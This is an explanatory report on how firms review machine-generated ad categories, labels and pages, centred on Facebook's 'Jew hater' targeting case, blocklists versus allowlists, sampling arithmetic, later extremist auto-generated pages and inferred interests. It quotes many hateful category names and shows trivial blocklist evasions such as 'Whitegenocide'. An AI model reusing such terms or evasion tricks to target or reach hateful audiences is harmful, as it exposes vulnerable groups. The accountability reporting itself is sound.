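# Reviewing machine-generated categories and labels before customers see them

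## How software creates categories, and what a review can check

Advertising platforms, online shops, photo services and chatbots sort people and things into categories and label them. On a large service, software does much of this sorting and labeling, and it produces more categories and labels than any employee has read. Reviewers decide which ones should exist and test whether they are applied to the right people or items, ideally before customers see the result.

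In September 2017 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, acted on a tip and logged into Facebook's advertising system. They found they could target advertisements at a group called "Jew hater". The group had 2,274 members, too few for Facebook to sell alone, so the reporters combined it with others, and Facebook approved their advertisement within 15 minutes. No Facebook employee had written the phrase. The reporters thought it most likely that users had entered such phrases in their profiles, as an interest, an employer or a field of study, and that software had turned the entries into options for advertisers.

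In this report, a category is a named group to which a system assigns people, items or content. A label is the word or phrase that a system attaches to one person, item or image. An audience segment is a category of people that a firm lets advertisers target, as Facebook did with "Jew hater". A taxonomy is an organised list of categories, often with broader and narrower levels. Google's *Topics API for Web*, which describes a way to tell advertisers what a browser's user is interested in, gives the taxonomy entry "/Arts & Entertainment/Music & Audio/Soul & R&B", which runs from broad to narrow with a slash before each level. A generator is the process that produces new categories or labels.

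### Five generators

How much a firm can check depends a good deal on whether anyone could write out everything that its generator might produce.

Facebook's generator in the ProPublica case copied words that users had typed. Nobody can list the output of such a generator in advance, because it depends on what people will type, but staff could print the current list from the database on any given day. Facebook's list had more than 3 million terms when the company withdrew them, according to Dunn's (2017) notice to developers, *Self-Reported Targeting*.

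Software can also infer an interest that the user never typed. González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018), in *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe*, collected the interests that Facebook had assigned to 4,577 people, along with the reason Facebook gave for each. About 72% of the assignments came from liking a page and 22% from clicking an advertisement. App installations, comments and Facebook's general guesses about relevance made up nearly all the rest, and users had added only 0.04% themselves. Facebook creates the interests in a separate step. The trade publication AdExchanger described it as using both automation and human review of signals such as trending topics and new pages to decide which interests to generate. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) reported more than 50,000 interests; González Cabañas and colleagues had earlier found 126,192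 different ones among their volunteers alone. Staff can print the current list of interests, although it keeps growing, but nobody can list in advance who will be assigned each one, because the assignments change as people use Facebook.

Many image recognition systems choose labels from a fixed list that their makers decide on. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that researchers use to train such systems, has 2,832 categories of people, which its creators took from WordNet, a database of English nouns. A reviewer can read every possible label on a list like this before the system applies any of them.

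A generator may instead recombine or group things that already exist. Solid Gold Bomb, a retailer selling through Amazon, had a script fit new words into the slogan "Keep Calm and Carry On" and post the resulting T-shirts for sale. Popular Science's *"Keep Calm And Rape," Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* shows some of the results. The retailer's founder, Michael Fowler, said he had cut a list of 202,000 words to around 1,100 and then used slightly more than 700, which still gave millions of combinations of words, styles, colours and sizes. No one would want to read all of those, but one person could have read the 700 words in about two hours, at ten seconds each, and "rape" would have stood out. "Knife" and "her" might not have, and the script combined them in a shirt that read "Keep Calm And Knife Her".

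Grouping can produce categories with no words to read. FLoC, a scheme Google tried out in its Chrome browser, grouped people with similar browsing habits into cohorts and gave each cohort an identifier instead of a name. Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* explains that Google planned to test whether members of a cohort were significantly more likely than other people to visit sites on sensitive subjects. If they were, the browser would return an empty identifier.

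When a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, writes freely, reviewers cannot print a complete list of what it might write. The model usually draws each next word at random from weighted options, so the same request can produce different text each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the most likely next word. When it drew words at random and the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. These requests invited harm, unlike a request to summarise customer reviews, so the percentages are no guide to the error rate of product labels. They do show that text absent from a handful of trials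 can still appear later, from the same model and the same request.

### Checking the name and checking the assignment

Reviewers can check whether a category or label should exist (a name check) and whether the right people or items are under it (an assignment check). "Jew hater" fails the name check even if every assignment was accurate, as they probably were if the reporters guessed correctly about the category's origin.

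In May 2015, two weeks after the photo-sharing site Flickr, then owned by Yahoo, began tagging pictures automatically, CNN (2015) reported that some photographs of concentration camps carried the tags "sport" and "jungle gym". Somebody reviewing only Flickr's list of tags would have approved both. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a tag and an image may each be unobjectionable and still do harm as a pair, and that identifying all such pairings beforehand is likely impossible. Even 1,000 tags and a million photographs make a billion possible pairs.

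*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports a name check of all 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of them (56%) as unsafe. Some of the names were slurs or profanity. Others were harmless as words but could offend when applied to a person, for instance by sorting people according to religion or sexual orientation. This second group overlaps with the categories that privacy law treats as sensitive, which reveal or imply matters such as health, religion, ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation.

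Yang and colleagues called the 1,239 remaining names "safe", meaning that they are not offensive in themselves. They cautioned that this does not make it possible, useful or ethical to infer such a name from a picture. For example, a photograph can hardly show that someone is a "philanthropist". They then assessed which of the remaining categories people could recognise by sight, and kept only 158.

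### Where a firm can step in

A firm can intervene earliest at the generator, by restricting it to produce fewer things or only approved ones. Google's *Building a more private web* describes a design in which a browser picks its user's interests from about 469 topics. People chose the topics, anyone can read them, and Google aims to leave out sensitive categories. This is an allowlist, a list of the only terms a system may use. A blocklist names the terms a system may not use and permits the rest.

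A blocklist takes less work to start, but somebody has to think of the bad terms, in every spelling. The Markup's *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* (2021) reports a test of the list that Google applied when advertisers searched for YouTube videos to advertise on. The reporters tried 86 hate terms that they had compiled with experts, and Google blocked fewer than a third. Almost all of those blocks could be avoided with a trivial change, such as making a term plural or removing a space. For example, Google blocked "White genocide" but accepted "Whitegenocide". After the reporters presented their findings, Google blocked 44 more of the terms, which left 14. When they asked about those, it blocked another 11, leaving three unblocked.

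The same blocklist also blocked terms that it should have allowed. The Markup (2021) found that Google, at least at first, refused "Muslim fashion" but allowed "Christian fashion". Deleting a category can also leave nearly the same audience available under another name. Facebook removed "BET", for Black Entertainment Television, from its advertising options but kept "BET Hip Hop Awards". The Markup (2022) calculated that the two audiences overlapped by 99 percent.

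Pre-release review is a name check or an assignment check done before customers can see or use the result. Reviewers need not read everything. González Cabañas and colleagues had software compare their 126,192 interests with 264 keywords on sensitive subjects and keep the 4,452 closest matches. Twelve researchers then divided up the shortlist so that each term got five votes, and a majority judged 2,092 terms to be sensitive. The method's weak point is that no person looks at what the software leaves out. In an early run, politicians' names scored low because "Angela Merkel" does not resemble any word in a dictionary of political terms, so the researchers had to compare Facebook's descriptive tag ("Politician") instead.

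*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses similarity between images rather than names. Google's advertising staff started with 400 million advertising images and cut them to about 400,000 by picking images likely to break policy, dropping duplicates and sampling for variety. A model that processes both text and images classified those, and the system copied each result to near-identical images, which doubled the number of advertisements it flagged. The process helped to remove more than 15% of the ad showings that broke Google's policy on sexual content. Copying results saves a great deal of work when bad items resemble one another, but it would do little to catch an offensive phrase that one user has typed once.

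The last point is monitoring after release, through complaints, audits or automatic checks on what customers see. There are good reasons to regard this as necessary for language models, not just as a fallback. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They try to estimate the risk at larger scales by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer and extrapolating from the highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of misuse at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but they can't identify which sentence will go wrong.

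### The arithmetic of sampling and reading

Suppose that a firm does have a printable list and reads part of it. If a share p of the terms is bad and staff read n terms at random, they will miss every bad one with probability (1 − p)^n, because each term they draw is clean with probability 1 − p. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad term is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

(Strictly, this treats the draws as independent. For a small sample from a list of millions the error is negligible.)

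If a list has 3 million terms and 1 in 10,000 is offensive, a rate chosen only for illustration, the list contains 300 offensive terms. A random sample of 10,000 terms has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Staff would have to read about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Medical researchers use the same calculation to plan trials. *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children* states that 300 subjects give a 63.3% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in 1 in 300 people.

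A sample with no bad terms doesn't show that the full list has none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes the "rule of three": if n cases show no event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. So a firm that reads 30,000 terms and finds nothing wrong can only say that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A list of 3 million terms could still contain 300 bad ones.

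Deleting the bad terms found in a random sample does little to clean the list. If 300 of 3 million terms are bad, a sample of 10,000 will contain one of them on average, and a sample of 30,000 will contain three. Random sampling is useful for estimating how bad a list is, but not for repairing it. Staff can get more from each bad term they find by searching for related ones. When ProPublica's reporters typed "jew h", two further categories appeared, which a random sample of reasonable size would have been unlikely to produce.

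Cost seems a poor reason for a large company to leave a list of machine-generated terms unread. González Cabañas and colleagues allowed ten seconds per term and concluded that their 126,000 interests would take one person 44 working days, which was too much for a university group. At the same speed, 3 million terms would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work, which is a modest expense for a company of Facebook's size. This estimate is probably low, since terms come in many languages and one reader's judgement may not be enough. Five readers per term would bring it to about 42,000 hours, which such a company could probably still afford.

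Checking free writing, by contrast, would occupy some 347,000 people working eight-hour shifts, assuming a billion outputs a day and ten seconds for each. The sampling formula still applies, but the sample is now the outputs that customers receive. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That makes one harmful answer a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any particular day.

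A firm that will not read its whole list may start with the terms that advertisers or users choose most. This covers most of what customers usually see, but offensive terms are often rare. When ProPublica looked, "How to burn jews" had an audience of two people and "Hitler did nothing wrong" had 15. Machine-made categories are also normally rare. Half of the interests that González Cabañas and colleagues collected belonged to three or fewer of their 4,577 volunteers. Staff who started with the most popular terms would reach such entries last, if at all. The firm can leave the unread terms on sale, where anyone who types in the right words can find them, or hold them back until somebody has read them, which means losing many small audiences, nearly all of them harmless, that some advertisers would have paid to reach.

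## Facebook's ad categories copied from user profiles

Until September 2017, Facebook offered advertisers categories that no one had read. The categories came from four boxes in users' profiles: school, field of study, employer and job title. The boxes accepted free text, so a user could enter "nurse" as a job title or "Jew hater" as a field of study. Facebook's software copied the entries into its ad-buying tool, labeled each one with the box it came from, and showed how many people were in the group.

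Advertisers found these groups by typing into a search field that suggested completions, so they could come across a category without already knowing it existed. When a Slate reporter typed "Kill Mus", the tool suggested "Kill Muslim radicals" (*Facebook's Offensive Ad Targeting Options Go Far Beyond "Jew Haters"*, 2017).

ProPublica found a Facebook ad category with a single member, so one user's profile entry was apparently enough to create a category that Facebook would sell. MarTech's *Facebook yanks education, employment, field of study and job title targeting* describes software that picked out entries shared by thousands of profiles, which can't be the full explanation. Facebook's minimum size applied to an ad's total audience, so a buyer could include a group of one person by adding a larger group, as Slate pointed out.

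### ProPublica's purchase

The "Jew hater" category had 2,274 people, which was below the minimum audience size. The tool suggested adding "Second Amendment", the American constitutional right to bear arms, which would have brought the audience to 119,000. ProPublica's reporters instead added three more anti-Semitic or pro-Hitler categories from the tool's suggestions, then two Nazi organisations that people had entered as employers. The total was still too small, so they added people interested in a German far-right party.

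| Category | Described to advertisers as | People |
|---|---|---|
| Jew hater | Field of study | 2,274 |
| How to burn jews | Field of study | 2 |
| History of "why jews ruin the world" | Field of study | 1 |
| Hitler did nothing wrong | Field of study | 15 |
| German Schutzstaffel (the Nazi SS) | Employer | 3,194 |
| Nazi Party | Employer | 2,449 |
| National Democratic Party of Germany | Interest | 194,600 |

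The reporters promoted an unrelated news article to that audience. They bought two more ads that combined "Jew hater" with other terms, and spent $30 on all three ads. Facebook approved each one within 15 minutes. The ads reached 5,897 people and drew 101 clicks and 13 likes, shares or comments.

Those 5,897 people may have included few self-described Jew haters. The first six groups in the table total 7,935 people, about 4% of the first advertisement's audience if nobody belonged to more than one group. ProPublica gave no breakdown of who saw what. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told the reporters that use of these audiences was "not common or widespread", which is plausible given their size, though only Facebook could check. The test is much better evidence about Facebook's approval process than about the reach of anti-Semitic advertising.

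On the approval screen for the first advertisement, Facebook replaced "Jew hater" with "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for anti-Semitism. It made almost the same substitution in the other two advertisements. The reporters did not explain this, but some part of Facebook's system had apparently already connected the phrase with a known topic. If so, Facebook could have used that connection to flag the category for a person to read.

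The reporters could not establish how long the categories had been on sale, and Facebook did not answer when they asked. In 2016 they had downloaded more than 29,000 of Facebook's ad categories and found nothing anti-Semitic. This is weak evidence that the anti-Semitic categories did not exist then, because Facebook later removed more than 3 million terms, about a hundred times as many as the reporters had collected.

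They also looked for similar categories aimed at other religions, such as "Muslim haters", and found none. Slate found "Killing Haji" and "Kill Muslimic Radicals" the day ProPublica published its report. An outsider who searches by guessing phrases will miss categories that are worded differently.

### The argument over the word "algorithm"

ProPublica reported that an algorithm, rather than a person, had created the categories. Facebook disputed this in a statement made on its behalf that evening, which said that users may have added such descriptions to their profiles, "but there's no algorithm involved" (CBS News, *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says*). Fortune's article, *Facebook Ads Could Be Programmed to Reach 'Jew Haters' and 'NaziParty' Workers* (Pullen, 2017), had attributed the algorithm explanation to Facebook itself and carries a correction. Six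 days after the first story, DW's *Facebook says sorry for anti-Semitic ads* (2017) still reported that the company blamed algorithms.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Both sides accepted that users had typed the phrases and that software had turned them into ad categories. Programmers would ordinarily call a program that copies text an algorithm. Facebook presumably meant that no software had inferred from people's behaviour that they hated Jews. In that narrower sense, it was probably right about where the names came from.

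The right fix depends on whether software copies categories from what people type in their profiles or infers them. If it copies them, everyone in the "Jew hater" group put themselves there, and a firm can prevent new categories by no longer drawing on those profile fields. If it infers them, that change won't stop it from generating more. The software may also place people in a group whose name they never wrote, so the firm needs to check who is assigned to each group as well as what the group is called.

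Facebook's denial did not cover everything the tool did. When Slate searched for "fourteen words", a white nationalist slogan, the tool suggested people who had entered "14/88", a neo-Nazi code, as their employer. The two share no letters, so software that matched only spelling is unlikely to have connected them. ProPublica presumed that the tool had suggested "Second Amendment" because it had found a correlation between gun enthusiasts and anti-Semites, but the tool may simply have offered a large and popular group. Either way, software was evidently choosing what to recommend, and it helped advertisers targeting hateful audiences find more of them.

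### From deleting terms to approving them

Facebook first deleted the categories the reporters had asked about, and most of the anti-Semitic ones were gone by the time the story appeared on Thursday, 14 September. Rob Leathern, a product management director, promised "new guardrails", and the company told ProPublica that it might limit the number of categories or examine them before buyers saw them.

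About an hour later, Slate tried the same thing with different words. Within a few minutes, its reporter had collected 18 hateful categories containing fewer than 1,000 people in total. They included "Nazi Elementary School" as a school and "Ku-Klux-Klan" (123 people) as an employer. Adding the same German far-right party raised the potential audience to 135,000. Facebook approved the ad, with a $20 budget, in one minute.

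Facebook then stopped deleting individual terms. That night, it announced in *Updates to Our Ad Targeting* (2017) that it was removing the self-reported fields from the tool "until we have the right processes in place". A spokesperson told MarTech that this meant all four free-text boxes, and later confirmed that the change did not affect campaigns already running.

According to MarTech, Facebook still used people's employment details to sort them into industries that advertisers could target. Staff can write the short list of industries themselves, so a user's odd entry can put that user in the wrong industry but can't add a new one. Aimclear, an advertising agency, searched "interests", a separate part of the tool, and still found employers and job titles there, according to its blog post *Contrary to Reports*. Aimclear wrote the post to reassure advertisers who wanted to reach particular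 professions, and did not test whether offensive terms had also survived in that part of the tool.

The following week, Facebook disclosed in Dunn's notice to developers and in *Removal of Self-Reported Terms for Ads Targeting* (2017) that it had removed more than 3 million terms. Dunn announced that staff had manually reviewed the most commonly used terms and would restore about 5,000 that met the company's rules, including "student", "nurse" and "marketer".

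Facebook restored 5,000 of more than 3 million terms, which is at most about 0.17%, or one in 600. These were the common terms, so they must have covered a far larger share of the people advertisers could previously reach. At the ten seconds per term that González Cabañas and colleagues allowed, one person could read all 5,000 in about 14 hours.

This change replaced a blocklist with an allowlist, which matters most for entries that nobody has anticipated. Previously, if a user invented a slur and entered it as their employer, it might have become a new option in the tool, and Facebook would have had to notice it. With the allowlist, such entries have no effect on the tool, however people spell them.

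An allowlist also makes reviewers' mistakes less harmful. Overlooking a term leaves some harmless audience unavailable, such as the graduates of a small college, whereas overlooking one on a blocklist system leaves "Killing Haji" on sale. But advertisers did lose fields that the Aimclear post described as essential for selling to businesses. Its author had hoped that Facebook would search the list for offensive words and delete those. Slate's 18 categories are a good reason to doubt that this would have worked.

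The review of the 5,000 terms covered only their names. The audience for an approved term such as "nurse" may still include people who are not nurses, because Facebook accepted users' entries without verifying them.

Dunn also announced a clearer advertising policy that barred advertisers from targeting ads using content that broke Facebook's Community Standards, its general rules for users. She added that Facebook already prohibited this. So the company had a suitable rule in September 2017, but nobody applied it to the list of terms before advertisers saw them.

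Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, responded publicly on 20 September. Jenkins (2017), in *Read Sheryl Sandberg's Full Letter Addressing Facebook's 'Jew-Haters' Ad Scandal*, reports that she committed Facebook to enforcing its rules against discriminatory targeting more tightly, adding human review to processes that had been automatic, and creating a programme to encourage users to report abuses of the advertising system. The Jewish Chronicle also quotes her admission that Facebook did not find the problem itself, "and that is also on us."

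She said people had used the terms too rarely for Facebook to discover them. This is believable, but it raises doubt about the third commitment. Ordinary users never saw the list of ad categories, and advertisers were unlikely to meet "How to burn jews" unless they typed something close to it. Reports from the public can help, as the tip to ProPublica did, but they depend on well-meaning people searching the ad categories for offensive terms, which few of them have any reason to do.

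The second commitment was the important one, and Dunn stated it more exactly, saying that human reviewers would examine "new ad targeting options prior to inclusion in our interfaces". Dunn did not specify how many people would do this, or whether they would review every new option or only a selection.

### Google's keywords and Twitter's audiences

Reporters tried similar searches on other advertising systems that week. In BuzzFeed News' *Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases*, Alex Kantrowitz described entering "why do jews ruin everything" in Google's tool for buying search ads. The tool returned 77 suggestions, including "jewish parasites". Entering "White people ruin" returned 14, including "black people ruin neighborhoods". BuzzFeed News bought ads targeting several of the suggested phrases, and the ads appeared 17 times before Google, alerted by the reporters,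 disabled all but one of the keywords.

Google's tool based its suggestions on search trends and the text of the page the advertiser wanted to promote. BuzzFeed News had chosen a news story containing relevant language, which may have contributed to some of the suggestions. Google did have some protection. When the reporters entered the categories Slate had found on Facebook, the tool refused three of them.

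Google could not have copied Facebook's solution outright. Facebook's advertisers chose from a catalogue of groups, while Google's choose words they expect people to search for, and nobody can approve all of those in advance. But Google can control which keywords its own tool recommends. Its head of advertising, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said the company had turned off the offensive suggestions and would work harder to prevent others. *Why Google Isn't Always Right*, in Wellesley College's The Spoke, reported that many more offensive keywords remained available.

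Twitter's numbers were much larger. According to The Daily Beast's *Twitter Says It Fixed 'Bug' That Let Marketers Target People*, Twitter's advertising tool estimated that 18.6 million users might respond to the term "Nazi" and 26.3 million to "wetback", a slur against Mexicans. Twitter matched ads to people by the subjects they posted about or searched for, so the 18.6 million might well have included users who condemned Nazis. Twitter blamed a bug and said it had fixed the problem, but in January 2020 the BBC was able to select "neo-Nazi", according to SiliconANGLE, with an estimated audience of 67,000 to 81,000 people in the United Kingdom.

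### Public pages made from the same entries

Facebook also creates pages from what people type into their profiles. When a user names an employer that has no page on Facebook, the software creates one and links the profile to it. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, told Tech Policy Press that Facebook does this to record people's clicks and see which pages they visit. Facebook itself has given little explanation. A help page that it later deleted mentioned two other sources for these pages, Wikipedia articles and users "checking in" at places that had no page.

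The software usually produces a harmless page for a shop or an office, but it treats "Al Qaidah" like any other employer. In 2019 an anonymous whistleblower complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook was exaggerating its success against extremism while making pages for extremists itself. The whistleblower had spent five months following the pages of 3,000 people with links to terrorist organisations, according to the BBC's *Facebook 'auto-generated' extremist video*.

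According to an Associated Press story in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), the complaint identified more than 30 automatically created pages for white supremacist groups. One, for "Aryan Brotherhood Headquarters", showed the office on a map and included a prompt for users to say whether they recommended it. A page for al-Qaida in the Arabian Peninsula had 277 likes, the group's Wikipedia entry and a photograph of the USS Cole, an American warship that al-Qaida bombed.

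That September, *Facebook still auto-generates Islamic State and al-Qaida pages* (Butler and Ortutay, 2019) described an update to the complaint. The update listed almost 200 pages that referred directly to the Islamic State, including "I love Islamic state", which Facebook had categorized as a political ideology. Facebook replied that people could not comment or post on such pages, and that it removed any that broke its rules but could not catch every one. Many of the pages in the Associated Press's earlier story had stayed up for more than six weeks, until 25 June, the day before a Facebook executive testified to Congress.

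Later counts came mostly from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. In May 2020 it searched Facebook for 221 white supremacist organisations and found 153 pages. Its report, *White Supremacist Groups Are Thriving on Facebook*, attributes 52 of them to users, which leaves 101 that Facebook had generated. After the report came out, Facebook removed all but two of the 101. One page Facebook had generated, for the anti-immigration group VDARE, linked to the group's website, even though Facebook warned anyone who clicked the link that the site broke its Community Standards.

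Facebook's executives do not always seem to have known how the pages were created. At a Senate hearing in September 2022, a senator showed Chris Cox, the chief product officer, a page for the Aryan Brotherhood. Cox answered that "we wouldn't have put this page up ourselves". Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Creates Pages for Terrorists and Extremists* explains that Facebook had put the page up itself.

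The human review that Facebook promised in 2017 was for new ad targeting options, so Dunn's wording did not cover these public pages. Many of the pages are also older than the promise, and a review of new names would not have covered them. In *Meta Creates Pages for ISIS, Undermining Anti-Terrorism Efforts* (2023), Tech Transparency Project counted 108 pages for the Islamic State and its offshoots, of which 63 dated from 2014 and 2015. But Facebook created four of the 108 in October 2022, five years after Sandberg's letter. It also generated a page for "Proud Boys USA" on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the United States Capitol, although it had banned the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in 2018.

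It is more likely that nobody checked the page names before the pages went up than that reviewers read them and missed these 108. One page was named "ISIS training camp", and Facebook had announced in 2018 that its detection technology focused on the Islamic State and al-Qaida. Even a simple blocklist would have caught that name. It would also have held up a few innocent businesses, since Isis is also the name of an Egyptian goddess and a stretch of the Thames, but a person could have cleared those. Reviewers might have missed other names, because more than half of the 108 pages had Arabic names, which an English-speaking reviewer would not have understood. Nobody outside the company knows how many pages its software makes, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

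The pages probably did more to help extremists than the ad categories had. Anyone could visit them, even without a Facebook account, and one for the Islamic State had nearly 7,000 likes. Liking a page also added it to the user's profile, which the Tech Transparency Project thought could help recruiters spot sympathisers. The group found that users had posted the Islamic State's logo and other propaganda on pages made from check-ins, even though Facebook said nobody could post on the pages. The pages carried a small "Unofficial Page" notice to show that no organisation ran them, but in 2023 it appeared only on computers, and most people use Facebook on a phone.

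Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users publish, but the Tech Transparency Project argues that Facebook may lose this protection for pages it creates itself. These pages are hard to classify because a user supplies the name and Facebook creates the rest of the page. The "Jew hater" ad category was similar, and there too Facebook emphasised the users' role.

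Meta, Facebook's parent company, acknowledged a fault in August 2022 after the watchdog group found 119 pages for white supremacist groups and estimated that Facebook had generated a fifth of them. A spokesperson said the company was "working to fix an auto generation issue" and described the number of affected pages as small, according to The Day's *Facebook bans hate speech but still makes money from white supremacists*. The four Islamic State pages came in October 2022.

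In 2024 reporters found two more automatically generated pages for American Patriots Three Percent, a militia that Meta had banned. Meta told Candid.Technology that one page had a single follower and was now gone, and that it could not confirm the other existed. These appear to be the latest known cases. The Tech Transparency Project's list of its Facebook reports runs to May 2026 but includes none devoted to such pages after February 2023. Meta may have fixed the software since then, or the people who searched for these pages may have moved on to other subjects.

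## Facebook's inferred interests after human review was promised

In 2017 Facebook withdrew profile fields that had supplied some of its ad categories, but advertisers could still choose from its interests, which software assigns to people based on what they do. Facebook had promised to have people review new targeting options before advertisers saw them, and the interests that reporters found over the next three years show how well that review worked.

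Facebook's software links an interest, such as "Buddhism", to certain pages and advertisements, and may add it to a user's list of interests when the user likes one of those pages or clicks one of those ads. It assigns sensitive interests in much the same way as others. *Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes* (González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2018), a conference paper on the same 4,577 volunteers, attributes 81% of the sensitive assignments to liking a page and 16% to clicking an ad.

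Facebook itself chooses the label for each inferred interest and then guesses which users it fits. Its software can detect only that a person paid attention to a subject, which is weak evidence of what the person thinks of it. One journalist told Gizmodo that Facebook had marked him as interested in Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group.

### Four findings, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that Facebook had an interest category called "treason". Experts told DR that the Russian authorities could have used it to locate about 65,000 people, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Facebook said it had included treason for its "historical significance" and was removing it because treason is illegal. This explanation did not address the experts' concern about the danger to the people in the category.

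Facebook does not give advertisers the names of the people they target, but an advertiser could show those people an ad that leads to a website and persuade visitors to identify themselves there. González Cabañas and colleagues roughly estimated that identifying people with a sensitive interest could cost as little as €0.015 each.

In October 2018 a gunman murdered 11 Jewish worshippers at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Within days, the news site The Intercept found that it could aim Facebook ads at 168,000 people interested in "white genocide conspiracy theory". The theory holds that outside forces want to exterminate white people, and prosecutors believed it may have motivated the gunman, according to the BBC's *Facebook sorry for 'white supremacist ad'*. The Intercept called its campaign "White Supremacy - Test", and a Facebook advertising employee approved it by hand. When the reporters asked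 about the category, Facebook deleted it and apologised. Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"* reports that about 157,000 of the 168,000 people lived outside the United States, mostly in Africa and Asia, and that it was unclear how many were automated accounts.

In 2017 Facebook had insisted that no algorithm was involved in "Jew hater". This time, the BBC reported, it stressed that an algorithm, not users, had created the category. That makes the failure harder to excuse, because Facebook had far more control over the words. In a statement printed by the NZ Herald, Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said that software and staff had both played a part in producing the category, but that "any newly added interests are ultimately approved by people." The promised check of names did exist. Facebook told Gizmodo that this term had passed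 its review in August 2018, and called the approval a mistake.

A Los Angeles musician who wanted to advertise a concert typed "black metal", a style of rock music, and Facebook suggested that he also target "National Socialist black metal". He complained to Facebook, which removed the category, and he tipped off the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019) reports that Facebook had blocked "Nazi", "Hitler", "white supremacy" and "Holocaust". But advertisers could still target nearly 95,000 people Facebook had listed as interested in Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. The audience for Josef Mengele, the concentration camp doctor, was 117,150 when the reporter first looked and 127,010 later. Advertisers could reach more than a million people through the categories for Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda chief, or Mussolini's National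 Fascist Party.

The newspaper spent $25 on test ads, which 4,153 people saw within 24 hours. Osborne answered that most of the categories broke Facebook's policies and "should have been caught and removed sooner". Blocking "Holocaust" while selling "Mengele" seems backwards, since museums and teachers have an obvious use for the "Holocaust" category.

In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, The Markup's *Want to find a misinformed public* (2020) reported that advertisers could target more than 78 million people interested in "pseudoscience". Facebook approved The Markup's ad for this group and, within minutes, a parallel one on Instagram. It removed the category two days after the reporter asked about it. Reuters noticed that "conspiracy theory" had also disappeared, and Facebook confirmed that it had paused some other interests while it evaluated its list, according to The Express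 Tribune's *Facebook gets rid of 'pseudoscience' ad-targeting category*.

### How the terms got past the reviewers

The rarity of the terms, which Sheryl Sandberg had given as the reason for the 2017 failure, doesn't explain these categories. "Jew hater" had 2,274 members, while "white genocide conspiracy theory" had about 74 times as many and "pseudoscience" more than 34,000 times as many. A reviewer who sorted the interests by audience size and read from the top would have reached "pseudoscience" early.

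The most likely reason nobody stopped "Pseudoscience" is that it was an old category. The Markup found it in ProPublica's list of ad categories from late 2016, and Facebook had promised to examine only new options. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same list contained "Chemtrail conspiracy theory", "New World Order (conspiracy theory)" and "Vaccine controversies", which had all disappeared by 2020. Facebook had withdrawn "Vaccine controversies" after the Guardian reported on it in 2019. It may have been removing old terms one at a time, as people complained, without looking for similar ones.

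"White genocide conspiracy theory" was new enough to go through the review, so its approval needs a different explanation. On its own, the name reads like the title of an encyclopedia article, and "conspiracy theory" even suggests disapproval. A reviewer who asked only whether this was a real subject, described without abuse, would have said yes. "Treason" would pass the same test. To catch either category, a reviewer would have to ask who might pay to reach the people listed under it and what might happen to them. It is unknown whether Facebook told its reviewers to ask this.

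Dividing the work between reviewers probably made abuse harder to catch. Facebook told the Los Angeles Times that its moderators should have removed the Nazi categories, but that a separate team checked the ads. The newspaper's ads contained only the word "test" or its logo. Reviewers who see only the ad cannot object to its audience, while an interest may have been approved months earlier by someone who could not know which ads would use it, and each may assume that the other will catch abuse. When The Intercept asked how its campaign had been approved, Facebook replied that the targeting had not technically broken its advertising policies, because Facebook itself had created the category.

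Even careful reviewers would disagree about many terms. The researchers who voted on González Cabañas and colleagues' shortlist of 4,452 interests were unanimous on about half and split three to two on 961, more than a fifth. If only one person reviews such a term, the decision depends a good deal on who that person is.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot judge a category by its name alone. When the Los Angeles Times tried to target fans of Skrewdriver, a white supremacist band, Facebook said the audience of 2,120 was too small and recommended additions. One was "NPD Group", the name of an American market research firm, which also suggests the NPD, a German far-right party. Facebook kept the category, saying it had found that the people in it were interested in the research firm. If so, it had done a useful assignment check. But its software had recommended the category to an advertiser seeking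 neo-Nazis, directly after a clothing brand associated with them, so some part of the system had apparently confused the two meanings.

### How many people had sensitive interests

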